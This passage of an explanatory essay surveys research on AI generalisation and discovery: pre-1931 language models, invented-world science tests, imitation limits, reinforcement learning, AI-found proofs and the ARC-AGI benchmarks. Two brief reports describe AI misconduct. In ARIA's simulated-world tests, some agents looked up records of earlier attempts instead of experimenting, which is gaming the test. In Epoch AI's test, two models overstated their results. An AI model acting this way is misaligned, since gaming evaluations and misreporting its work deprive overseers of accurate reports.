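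Rarity doesn't fully explain why these languages are difficult. All six agents did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has 16 times as many public repositories. Brainfuck's inventor made it awkward on purpose, and an experienced Python programmer would struggle with it too. Tasks such as sorting a list or finding a common divisor are standard exercises, so the benchmark tests whether a model can express known algorithms in unfamiliar notation. Even the notation isn't entirely new, because some programs in all these languages are on the web.

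### Controlling the training data completely

Researchers who train a model from scratch can know exactly how unfamiliar each test case is. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, did this with about seven million generated formulas in one variable, x. Each formula used up to six operations from a list that included addition, division, sine and square root. The model received 1,000 values of x with their results and had to write a formula that reproduced all the results.

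Distance between formulas was measured in two ways. Structural distance depends on how the operations fit together, and behavioural distance depends on the shape of the graph. For example, sin(x) and exp(x) have similar structures but very different graphs, while log(exp(x)) has the same graph as x but a different structure.

In the first experiment, they trained models on three sets of a million formulas, one with varied structures, one with varied behaviour and one with both. They tested each model on new formulas chosen in each of the three ways. The table gives the share of formulas the models got right at the first attempt.

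| Training formulas | Tested on varied structures | Tested on varied behaviour | Tested on variety in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied structures | 18.4% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Varied behaviour | 10.6% | 30.5% | 9.9% |
| Variety in both | 19.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% |

On the test with varied structures, which was out of distribution for both models, the model trained on varied behaviour got 10.6% right and the one trained on varied structures and behaviour got 19.5% right. Broader training nearly doubled success there, but it lowered the score on the test with varied behaviour. The broadly trained model got 18.9% right on that test, compared with 30.5% for the model trained for exactly that kind of test. A developer who looked only at results on familiar cases would have chosen the specialised model.

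All three training sets came from the same seven million formulas, sampled with different probabilities. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making a kind of formula more or less common in training, but not the effect of excluding it. To study exclusion, Voigt and colleagues trained models only on the 80% of formulas closest to the centre of the collection and tested them on the remaining 20%.

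Excluding unusual graphs did not affect accuracy, which was 13.1% on both familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. Excluding unusual structures reduced accuracy from 18.8% to 13.0%. The models could produce new behaviour by combining operations in familiar ways, but were worse at writing formulas with unfamiliar structures. Similarly, networks tested on SCAN could join familiar phrases but had trouble when a verb appeared in a new kind of command.

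Larger models did better, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying computation by the same factor. The accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures also widened. Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers have a fundamental bottleneck, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Accuracy improved just as slowly on familiar cases, so the slow improvement isn't specific to generalisation. They also trained only transformers, with at most eight layers, and the models answered without a chain of thought. However, the study has an advantage over any study of a commercial model because the distance between its training and test material is known.

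When the test formulas came from a different distribution than the training data, the ones that models solved were on average closer to the training examples than the ones they failed on. Voigt and colleagues describe this as a kind of fuzzy retrieval. However, a formula with an unusual structure may also be harder to work out from its values, so the effects of distance and difficulty are not easy to separate.

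### A model that has read nothing after 1930

A model trained only on text from before 1931 has no training data about computers, so it can be tested on modern tasks without contamination. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They ended the data at 1930 because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

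To measure how training on old text affected performance, the researchers also trained a model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on modern web pages. Talkie did worse than the modern model on standard tests. About half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

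The most revealing test used Python, a language first released in 1991. The researchers gave each model a few Python functions as examples and asked it to write others. Each model had 100 attempts per problem and needed only one to be correct. This standard is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time.

Models trained on old text did far worse at writing programs than matching models trained on modern data that included code, but they improved slowly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

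Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but changing one character is a small step that the model might make by chance in 100 attempts. The improvement with size is more interesting, since it can't come from having read more Python. It shows that learning to predict old books gives a model some ability to pick up a completely new notation from examples. The results don't show how far that ability would grow in a much larger model.

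The researchers also tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. They measured surprisal as the average number of bits per byte of text, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Surprisal increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This gives a rough picture of how the world drifts away from a training distribution over time.

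Keeping later facts out of the training data was difficult. Some documents have the wrong date, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. The researchers filtered the text for anachronisms, but *Introducing talkie* reports that the model still learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, along with some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Facts like these wouldn't help the model with Python, but leaked material about physics could invalidate a test of scientific discovery.

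Training talkie to hold conversations introduced another modern influence. At first the researchers used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead of modern instruction data. Later they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version answered in modern-style lists after this process.

Poor data may explain some of talkie's weaknesses. Software transcribed the old pages from scans and made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions people had typed out. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Talkie is also small by current standards. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on 60 times as many tokens.

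Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3 (2020), in summer 2026, but apparently had not done so by early December. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be several years behind the leading systems, so its failures would be weak evidence of what those systems cannot do.

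### Rediscovering relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test, in which an AI system would try to rediscover known breakthroughs such as relativity, evolution or quantum mechanics. The system can propose experiments, and the testers consider whether each one would have been possible at the time.

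Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a version of this with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. According to 张's summary of a report in *Nature*, Hla gave the model observations that had puzzled physicists, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them faster, which was hard to explain if light was a continuous wave. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in separate packets, which explained the effect.

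One answer from Machina Mirabilis included the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. The model didn't develop the suggestion, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books. It also didn't arrive at general relativity when Hla gave it the thought experiment behind the theory, in which a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity or acceleration is pressing them to the floor.

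The answer about light is weak evidence of discovery. Someone who already knows the right theory can pick out one promising sentence from many attempts, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no way to tell which sentence to pursue. Isaac Newton had also proposed that light consists of particles, so old books already contained the idea that light comes in separate pieces.

The model's failure is equally weak evidence that AI can't make such discoveries. Machina Mirabilis is smaller than talkie, and almost every human physicist of the time also failed to discover relativity. Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that even a modern language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's premises but not invent them. A small model's failure doesn't test that claim.

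The cutoff date also affects what a success would mean. Einstein published the principle behind the lift thought experiment in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could start from it, while one trained only on pre-1900 text would have to find it or be given it as a hint. The later date makes the test easier but more realistic, because Einstein also had years of earlier work to build on.

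### Invented laws for current models

Because nobody can remove relativity from a leading model already trained on text about it, researchers can instead test the model on invented laws of nature that they keep secret. ARIA, a British research funding agency, describes such an experiment in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. An AI system could run experiments with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours before submitting its theory of the world's rules.

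GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in the chemistry world. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules. ARIA reports a large improvement among models released over the previous six months.

These models can therefore discover some rules they have never read, at least in small artificial worlds. The scoring was generous, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs and didn't penalise wrong rules, so a model could score well even if half the rules it proposed were false. The rules may also be easier to find than real laws, since a simulation has no faulty instruments and every relevant quantity is visible.

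Even invented worlds can be contaminated. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so ARIA had to block access to old files. ARIA also warns that worlds designed with a model's help could favour models, since a rule that one model generates may be easy for another to guess.

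## Whether learning from human text confines a model to what people have written

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. A common argument is that they therefore can't outdo those people, because training rewards a model for giving high probabilities to the words people used, and a model that did this perfectly would write exactly what people write.

In one setting this conclusion is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k experts who answer questions, and a learner that sees many answers, each from an expert chosen at random. The learner with the lowest possible loss gives answer y to question x with probability

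f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives that answer. The learner's average score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. If three experts score 60%, 70% and 80%, a perfect copy scores 70%.

The theorem assumes that the learner is trained only to predict and answers by drawing at random from its predictions. Language models usually meet neither assumption.

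### What prediction requires

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone keeping a harbour's tide log only has to read a gauge and write down the number. Predicting that number in advance requires knowing how the Moon, the Sun and the shape of the harbour affect the water. Someone can fill a web page with products of six-digit numbers with the help of a calculator, but a model that predicts the page has to do the multiplication itself. Perfect prediction would therefore require abilities that many of the writers didn't have.

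*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes training data designed to force this kind of inference. A new random program generates each sequence of symbols, so memorising old sequences doesn't help. To reach the lowest possible loss, the model has to work out from the symbols so far which programs could have produced them, and weight each program's prediction by how well it explains those symbols.

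Ordinary training data don't always force a model to learn the rule behind them. The orbit model of Vafa and colleagues predicted planetary positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. A model may also have learned more than the people who wrote its training text knew, but not show it in its answers. If most people give the same wrong answer to a riddle, that answer is the best prediction of the text that follows, even if the model could work out the right one. Better answers then depend on how outputs are selected from the model's predictions, or on further training.

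### Outplaying the players

Several fallible people can be more reliable together than any of them alone. Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. The chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Lowering a language model's temperature, a setting written as τ, can have an effect similar to a vote among its sources. The usual method raises each predicted probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that players in a chess position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of three blunders, each 20% of the time. At τ = 1, a model that copies these players perfectly blunders 60% of the time. At τ = 0.1, it plays the best move 99.7% of the time.

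Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million weights on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data included only the moves and the result, not the board or the rules. They trained each model only on games between players below a certain rating, then rated it by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

| Highest player rating in training | Model's rating at τ = 0.001 |
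|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its players |

The first two models clearly outplayed everyone they had learned from. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

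Zhang and colleagues think the third model didn't improve on its players because their moves were less varied. A majority vote removes errors only if people make different ones, and it makes errors that most people share more frequent. If three people vote independently and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. The researchers therefore say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

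*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and describes two others. In skill selection, a model relies on different experts for different questions. In skill generalisation, it combines what different experts know to answer a question that none could answer alone. Both effects depend on diverse training data, and web text is very diverse.

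### Rewards for correct answers

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives a reward r of 1 to a correct attempt and 0 to a wrong one. In a common version, each attempt then receives the score

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct attempts score +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58.

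Reinforcement learning can reward a model for correct answers instead of training it to imitate human text. A correct solution then earns the full reward even if no person would have written it. KataGo, for example, became stronger than the best human Go players mainly by playing against itself.

However, if all eight attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model already succeeding sometimes, so researchers disagree about whether it creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

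Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model (the base model) solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and that training raises the 20% to 80% but lowers the 1% to zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

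Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many open models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses didn't explain the base models' success. When the researchers read the working for 25 school problems that a base model rarely solved, they found at least one correct chain of thought for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning had drawn out solutions the base models could already produce.

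Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, showed that much of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a limit on length cuts off more of them. In one comparison, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's. Yang rechecked nine trained models at the usual length limits, and none of the apparent reversals remained significant after a full statistical correction. With longer limits and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their base model when given many attempts, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

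The real losses came from a small minority of problems. One base model solved two competition problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. On average the trained models did better on hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, they gave the same wrong answer every time.

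### When an ability counts as new

A base model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it can already write any proof. But if a proof has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of one half, the chance of writing the whole proof is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would produce the right answer after an astronomical number of attempts. It is therefore more useful to ask whether training lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before in any practical number of attempts.

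Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that a model can develop new reasoning strategies during reinforcement learning. They trained a small transformer from scratch on puzzles in which fixed rules replace groups of letters with single letters. The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, too few to write out the ordinary steps on the harder puzzles. The base model solved 17.5% of the test puzzles within 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved hard puzzles within 16 attempts.

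It did so by learning to combine steps. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The trained model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in a single step, although every step in its original training data used only one rule. The reward depended on the final letter and the format of the answer, so nobody had told the model to look for shortcuts. A comparison model that learned only from its own successful attempts also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Reinforcement learning also penalises steps that are more common in failed attempts, which probably explains the difference.

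What a model learns through reinforcement learning still depends on the abilities it starts with. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts, but a model that had learned every skill separately, and had never seen two of them combined, didn't improve at all. This matches what Sun and colleagues found when they trained mathematical skills separately. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on a number puzzle extended their skills to longer puzzles and to expressions with unfamiliar structures.

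Larger systems also give mixed results. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better in two attempts after reinforcement learning than its base model did in sixteen. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion weights improved when given one attempt, but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% when given 64 attempts. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of existing skills, but not reliably. Even the sceptical reading doesn't support the imitation argument, because a base model that finds a better-than-human solution once in 1,000 attempts can learn to find it every time.

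### Learning without human data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no human text in training in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started with two untrained transformers. One wrote short programs in a language like Brainfuck, and the other learned to predict their output one byte at a time.

The researchers estimated how each of the first model's outputs would change the second model's weights, and gave a high reward when that change was large and lined up with the changes training had made so far. Rewarding the first model only for output that was hard to predict would have favoured random noise, which is the hardest to predict but teaches nothing. Noise scores poorly under the researchers' rule because the weight changes it causes don't add up in a consistent direction. Output that the second model already predicts well also scores poorly, because it hardly changes the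 weights.

The second model became better at predicting English text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it had never trained on any of them. Its loss followed the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, E is the level the loss approaches, and A and α are constants fitted to each kind of data. Random programs in the same language led to much slower progress, so the gradual choice of better exercises mattered. The researchers did use natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so human data had a small indirect influence.

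The result shows that a model can learn general patterns, such as copying and repetition, without human examples, though this model learned nothing beyond human ability. According to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), the researchers stressed that a model can't learn facts about the world this way.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics gives the most direct evidence that models can go beyond what people have written, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data.

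In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that, for some fixed ε above zero, arbitrarily large sets of n points can have at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. The ε in this proof is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

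Removing errors by voting can't explain this result. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

Most of the mathematics the model used was already known. Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from larger and larger algebraic systems, called number fields. Mathematicians had already built the required sequences of number fields and used them in coding theory. Alon and colleagues say the new step was letting these systems grow without limit, whereas earlier work on similar counting problems had kept the system fixed.

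People chose the problem, checked the proof and simplified it, but the model produced the mathematics in a single run. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians, says nobody had found the proof before because it required someone to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a statement that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know the relevant theory. Melanie Matchett Wood, a co-author, thinks the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one with similar effort, according to a passage a reader quotes on Marcus's blog.

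Timothy Gowers, another co-author, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. A hint of k bits counts for roughly 2^k, because an expert could try every possible hint of that length. He guesses that the disproof was fairly easy by this standard, since "look for a counterexample" is a short hint and much of the rest was in the literature. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, which he thought would have required a major new idea, but he expected AI to keep improving at mathematics.

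*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, made up of many agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that arrived at the same central approach over 15 rounds of exploration without internet access.

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials. The conjecture was that such a function can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Baez (2026) gives the function:

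F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could tell from this output which input produced it. For the second input, xy is −3/2, and the first number in the output is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that Fable's work led to the function. The function is easy to check. According to Alberto (2026), a writer on AI, the mathematician Terence Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force could have found it.

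The essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued in August that such results were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and that AI had not yet developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude, as described in Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach, but told readers that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The first version was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

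This is a proof, not a counterexample, so Gowers's reason for relief no longer applies. Since Alpöge guided the early work, it is weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can do alone, though it is stronger evidence of what a model can do with a mathematician. The length of the Lean proof is a poor measure of how many new ideas it needed, because a formal proof spells out every routine step and a later version had only 76,000 lines.

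### Where answers are hard to check

Alberto argues that mathematics was the first serious discipline in which AI excelled because its answers are the easiest to check. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts without human help, and a model can also use one while it works. Nothing similar exists for essays, and a laboratory experiment may take months. Another reader quotes Marcus as giving a related explanation for the unit distance result, which he credits to patient exploration of possibilities that most mathematicians would find too exhausting.

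These are good reasons not to assume that success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. But the imitation argument still fails, because if training on human text confined models to what people had written, it would do so even in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a different reason for thinking that language models can't invent premises like Einstein's. He distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, from induction, which finds patterns in data, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at deduction and induction but incapable of abduction.

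His case rests on how little data Einstein had. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction error would have had almost no reason to replace the theory. Einstein instead relied on thought experiments about what a person would feel while falling or in a closed lift. Zahavy concludes that a model needs a simulated physical world in which it can act, so that it can run such thought experiments itself.

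The history does show that fitting data wasn't enough. But Zahavy describes another motive, the conflict between Newton's instant action at a distance and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. He accepts that an AI might find such a conflict by reading, and he doesn't show that a physical simulation is the only way to get from the conflict to a new premise. People have written a great deal about falling and riding in lifts, and a model might be able to reason from those descriptions. Einstein's account of his own thinking is evidence only of how one person made the discovery.

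The mathematical results don't refute Zahavy either, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. But they make it harder to claim that language models in general lack invention.

Inventing an AI training method is a more practical test of invention than rediscovering relativity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

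The Fable models had disproved the Jacobian conjecture only months earlier, so success on one kind of open problem didn't carry over to another. The lack of a checkable answer can't be the whole explanation, because an experiment can measure how well a training method works. But each experiment takes time and money, while a proof checker can test many ideas quickly and for little money. The test also had only one target method, which is a small sample, and it doesn't show how many human researchers would have matched that method on the same budget.

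Two newer models already had information about the human method when Epoch AI tested them. They did better but didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty seems to be making a known method work.

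## Working out new rules during the test

Working out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle is a smaller discovery than inventing a better training method, and researchers can test it hundreds of times with puzzles they keep secret. Solving such puzzles requires test-time adaptation, which means learning from the test case itself by reasoning about it, keeping notes, searching for a solution or changing the network's weights.

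### Intelligence as efficient learning

The best-known tests of this ability began with François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure of a machine's intelligence, because developers can give a machine almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things, but a chess program may be able to do nothing else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this measure, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

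The measure also takes account of how far the training examples are from the test. Chollet defines a task's generalisation difficulty as

H(S | T) / H(S)

T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. If T already works on the test, producing S from T takes almost no extra code, so the difficulty is close to 0. If T doesn't help produce S, the difficulty is close to 1.

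By this measure, the copying task that Marcus's network failed was easy, since the shortest program that copies even numbers also copies odd ones. The formula measures difficulty for an ideal learner that always finds the shortest program, but real networks often don't. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, and Chollet did not calculate the difficulty of his own puzzles.

### A small grid puzzle

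Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The puzzles involve no language or school knowledge, only ideas about objects, contact, goals, counting and simple geometry. These ideas are close to what people seem to be born with.

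Here is a simple puzzle of this kind, with grids four squares high. In the first pair, a red square moves from the top of an otherwise empty column to the bottom. In the second pair, a blue square moves from the top of a column to just above a grey square at the bottom. The new grid has a blue square at the top of an otherwise empty column.

Most people would move the blue square to the bottom, because the squares in both examples seem to fall until something stops them. But the rule "red squares move down three places and blue squares move down two" also fits both examples, and it would leave the blue square one place above the bottom. The examples aren't enough to determine which rule is right, so a solver also needs roughly the same inductive bias as a person. This is why Chollet listed the knowledge he assumed solvers would have.

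### From grids to games

The ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. It has the same format, with new puzzles meant to be more informative about reasoning models. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people can solve all of them without training.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player is not told what the shapes are, how the game works or how to win, and has to find out by acting.

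Chollet suggested in 2019 that letting the solver interact with a puzzle might make a better test. Interaction also makes it easier to choose between rules that fit the same observations. In a game version of the falling squares, a player could drop a blue square down an empty column and see where it stops.

The score compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with the number used by the median person who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than that person. The comparison leaves out people who never finished the level, so this standard is higher than it sounds. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the average person tested scored 48%.

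### The record from 2020 to 2026

Progress on the first version was slow for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The best entries in the first public competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of operations in a purpose-built programming language (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, 2026).

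In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that writes a long chain of thought, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a cost limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which Chollet's design allowed. By November 2025, The Decoder was describing the benchmark as effectively solved.

The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% in the results announced on 4 December 2026, and that three other teams also passed 85%. These systems ran offline, so they couldn't use a commercial model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the competition's limit on computation as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each.

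Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster still. The best model scored 0.51% at the launch in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and runs its actions. That run cost about $26,000. With a different harness, the same model scored 99.9% for about $19,000. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%, and the best offline entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

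### Writing programs and keeping notes

Frieder (2026) combined several kinds of test-time adaptation in one of the top-ranked offline systems of 2026, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The system is built on an open language model with 176 billion weights. For grid puzzles, several copies of the model separately write and test programs that should turn the first grid of every pair into the second. Another copy then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers.

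Testing a program on the examples eliminates many wrong rules. In the falling puzzle, "move every coloured square to the bottom row" fails on the second pair. But "red moves three places and blue moves two" passes on both pairs, so the system still depends on the language model's bias towards more natural rules.

In the games, Frieder's agents test a guess by trying a few actions at a time. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain available after the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The system scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. It did not change any weights in response to the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its context and files.

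Chollet thought in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could handle his puzzles. He suggested searching for programs in a language designed with core knowledge built in. He was right that searching for programs would work, but in Frieder's system a neural network writes them.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses hand-written pattern detectors and an evolutionary search instead of a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the competition in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, better than either alone. The best systems of 2026 scored far higher.

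### Training on the test puzzle

Another approach changes the network's weights during the test. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the practice puzzles and on the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each pair was written as one sequence of tokens, the first grid followed by the second. The network also learned a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, used to identify which rule to apply. To answer, it received the new grid and continued the sequence. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

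CompressARC uses even less data. It trains a new network on each puzzle, with no other examples, so contamination can't explain its results. According to ARC Prize, it solves about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. Gradient descent can therefore find some unfamiliar rules from about three examples, at least when the designer has chosen a suitable architecture.

Both methods did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where Vakde's network scored 7% and CompressARC about 4%. But Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026.

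### The notation Astra made up

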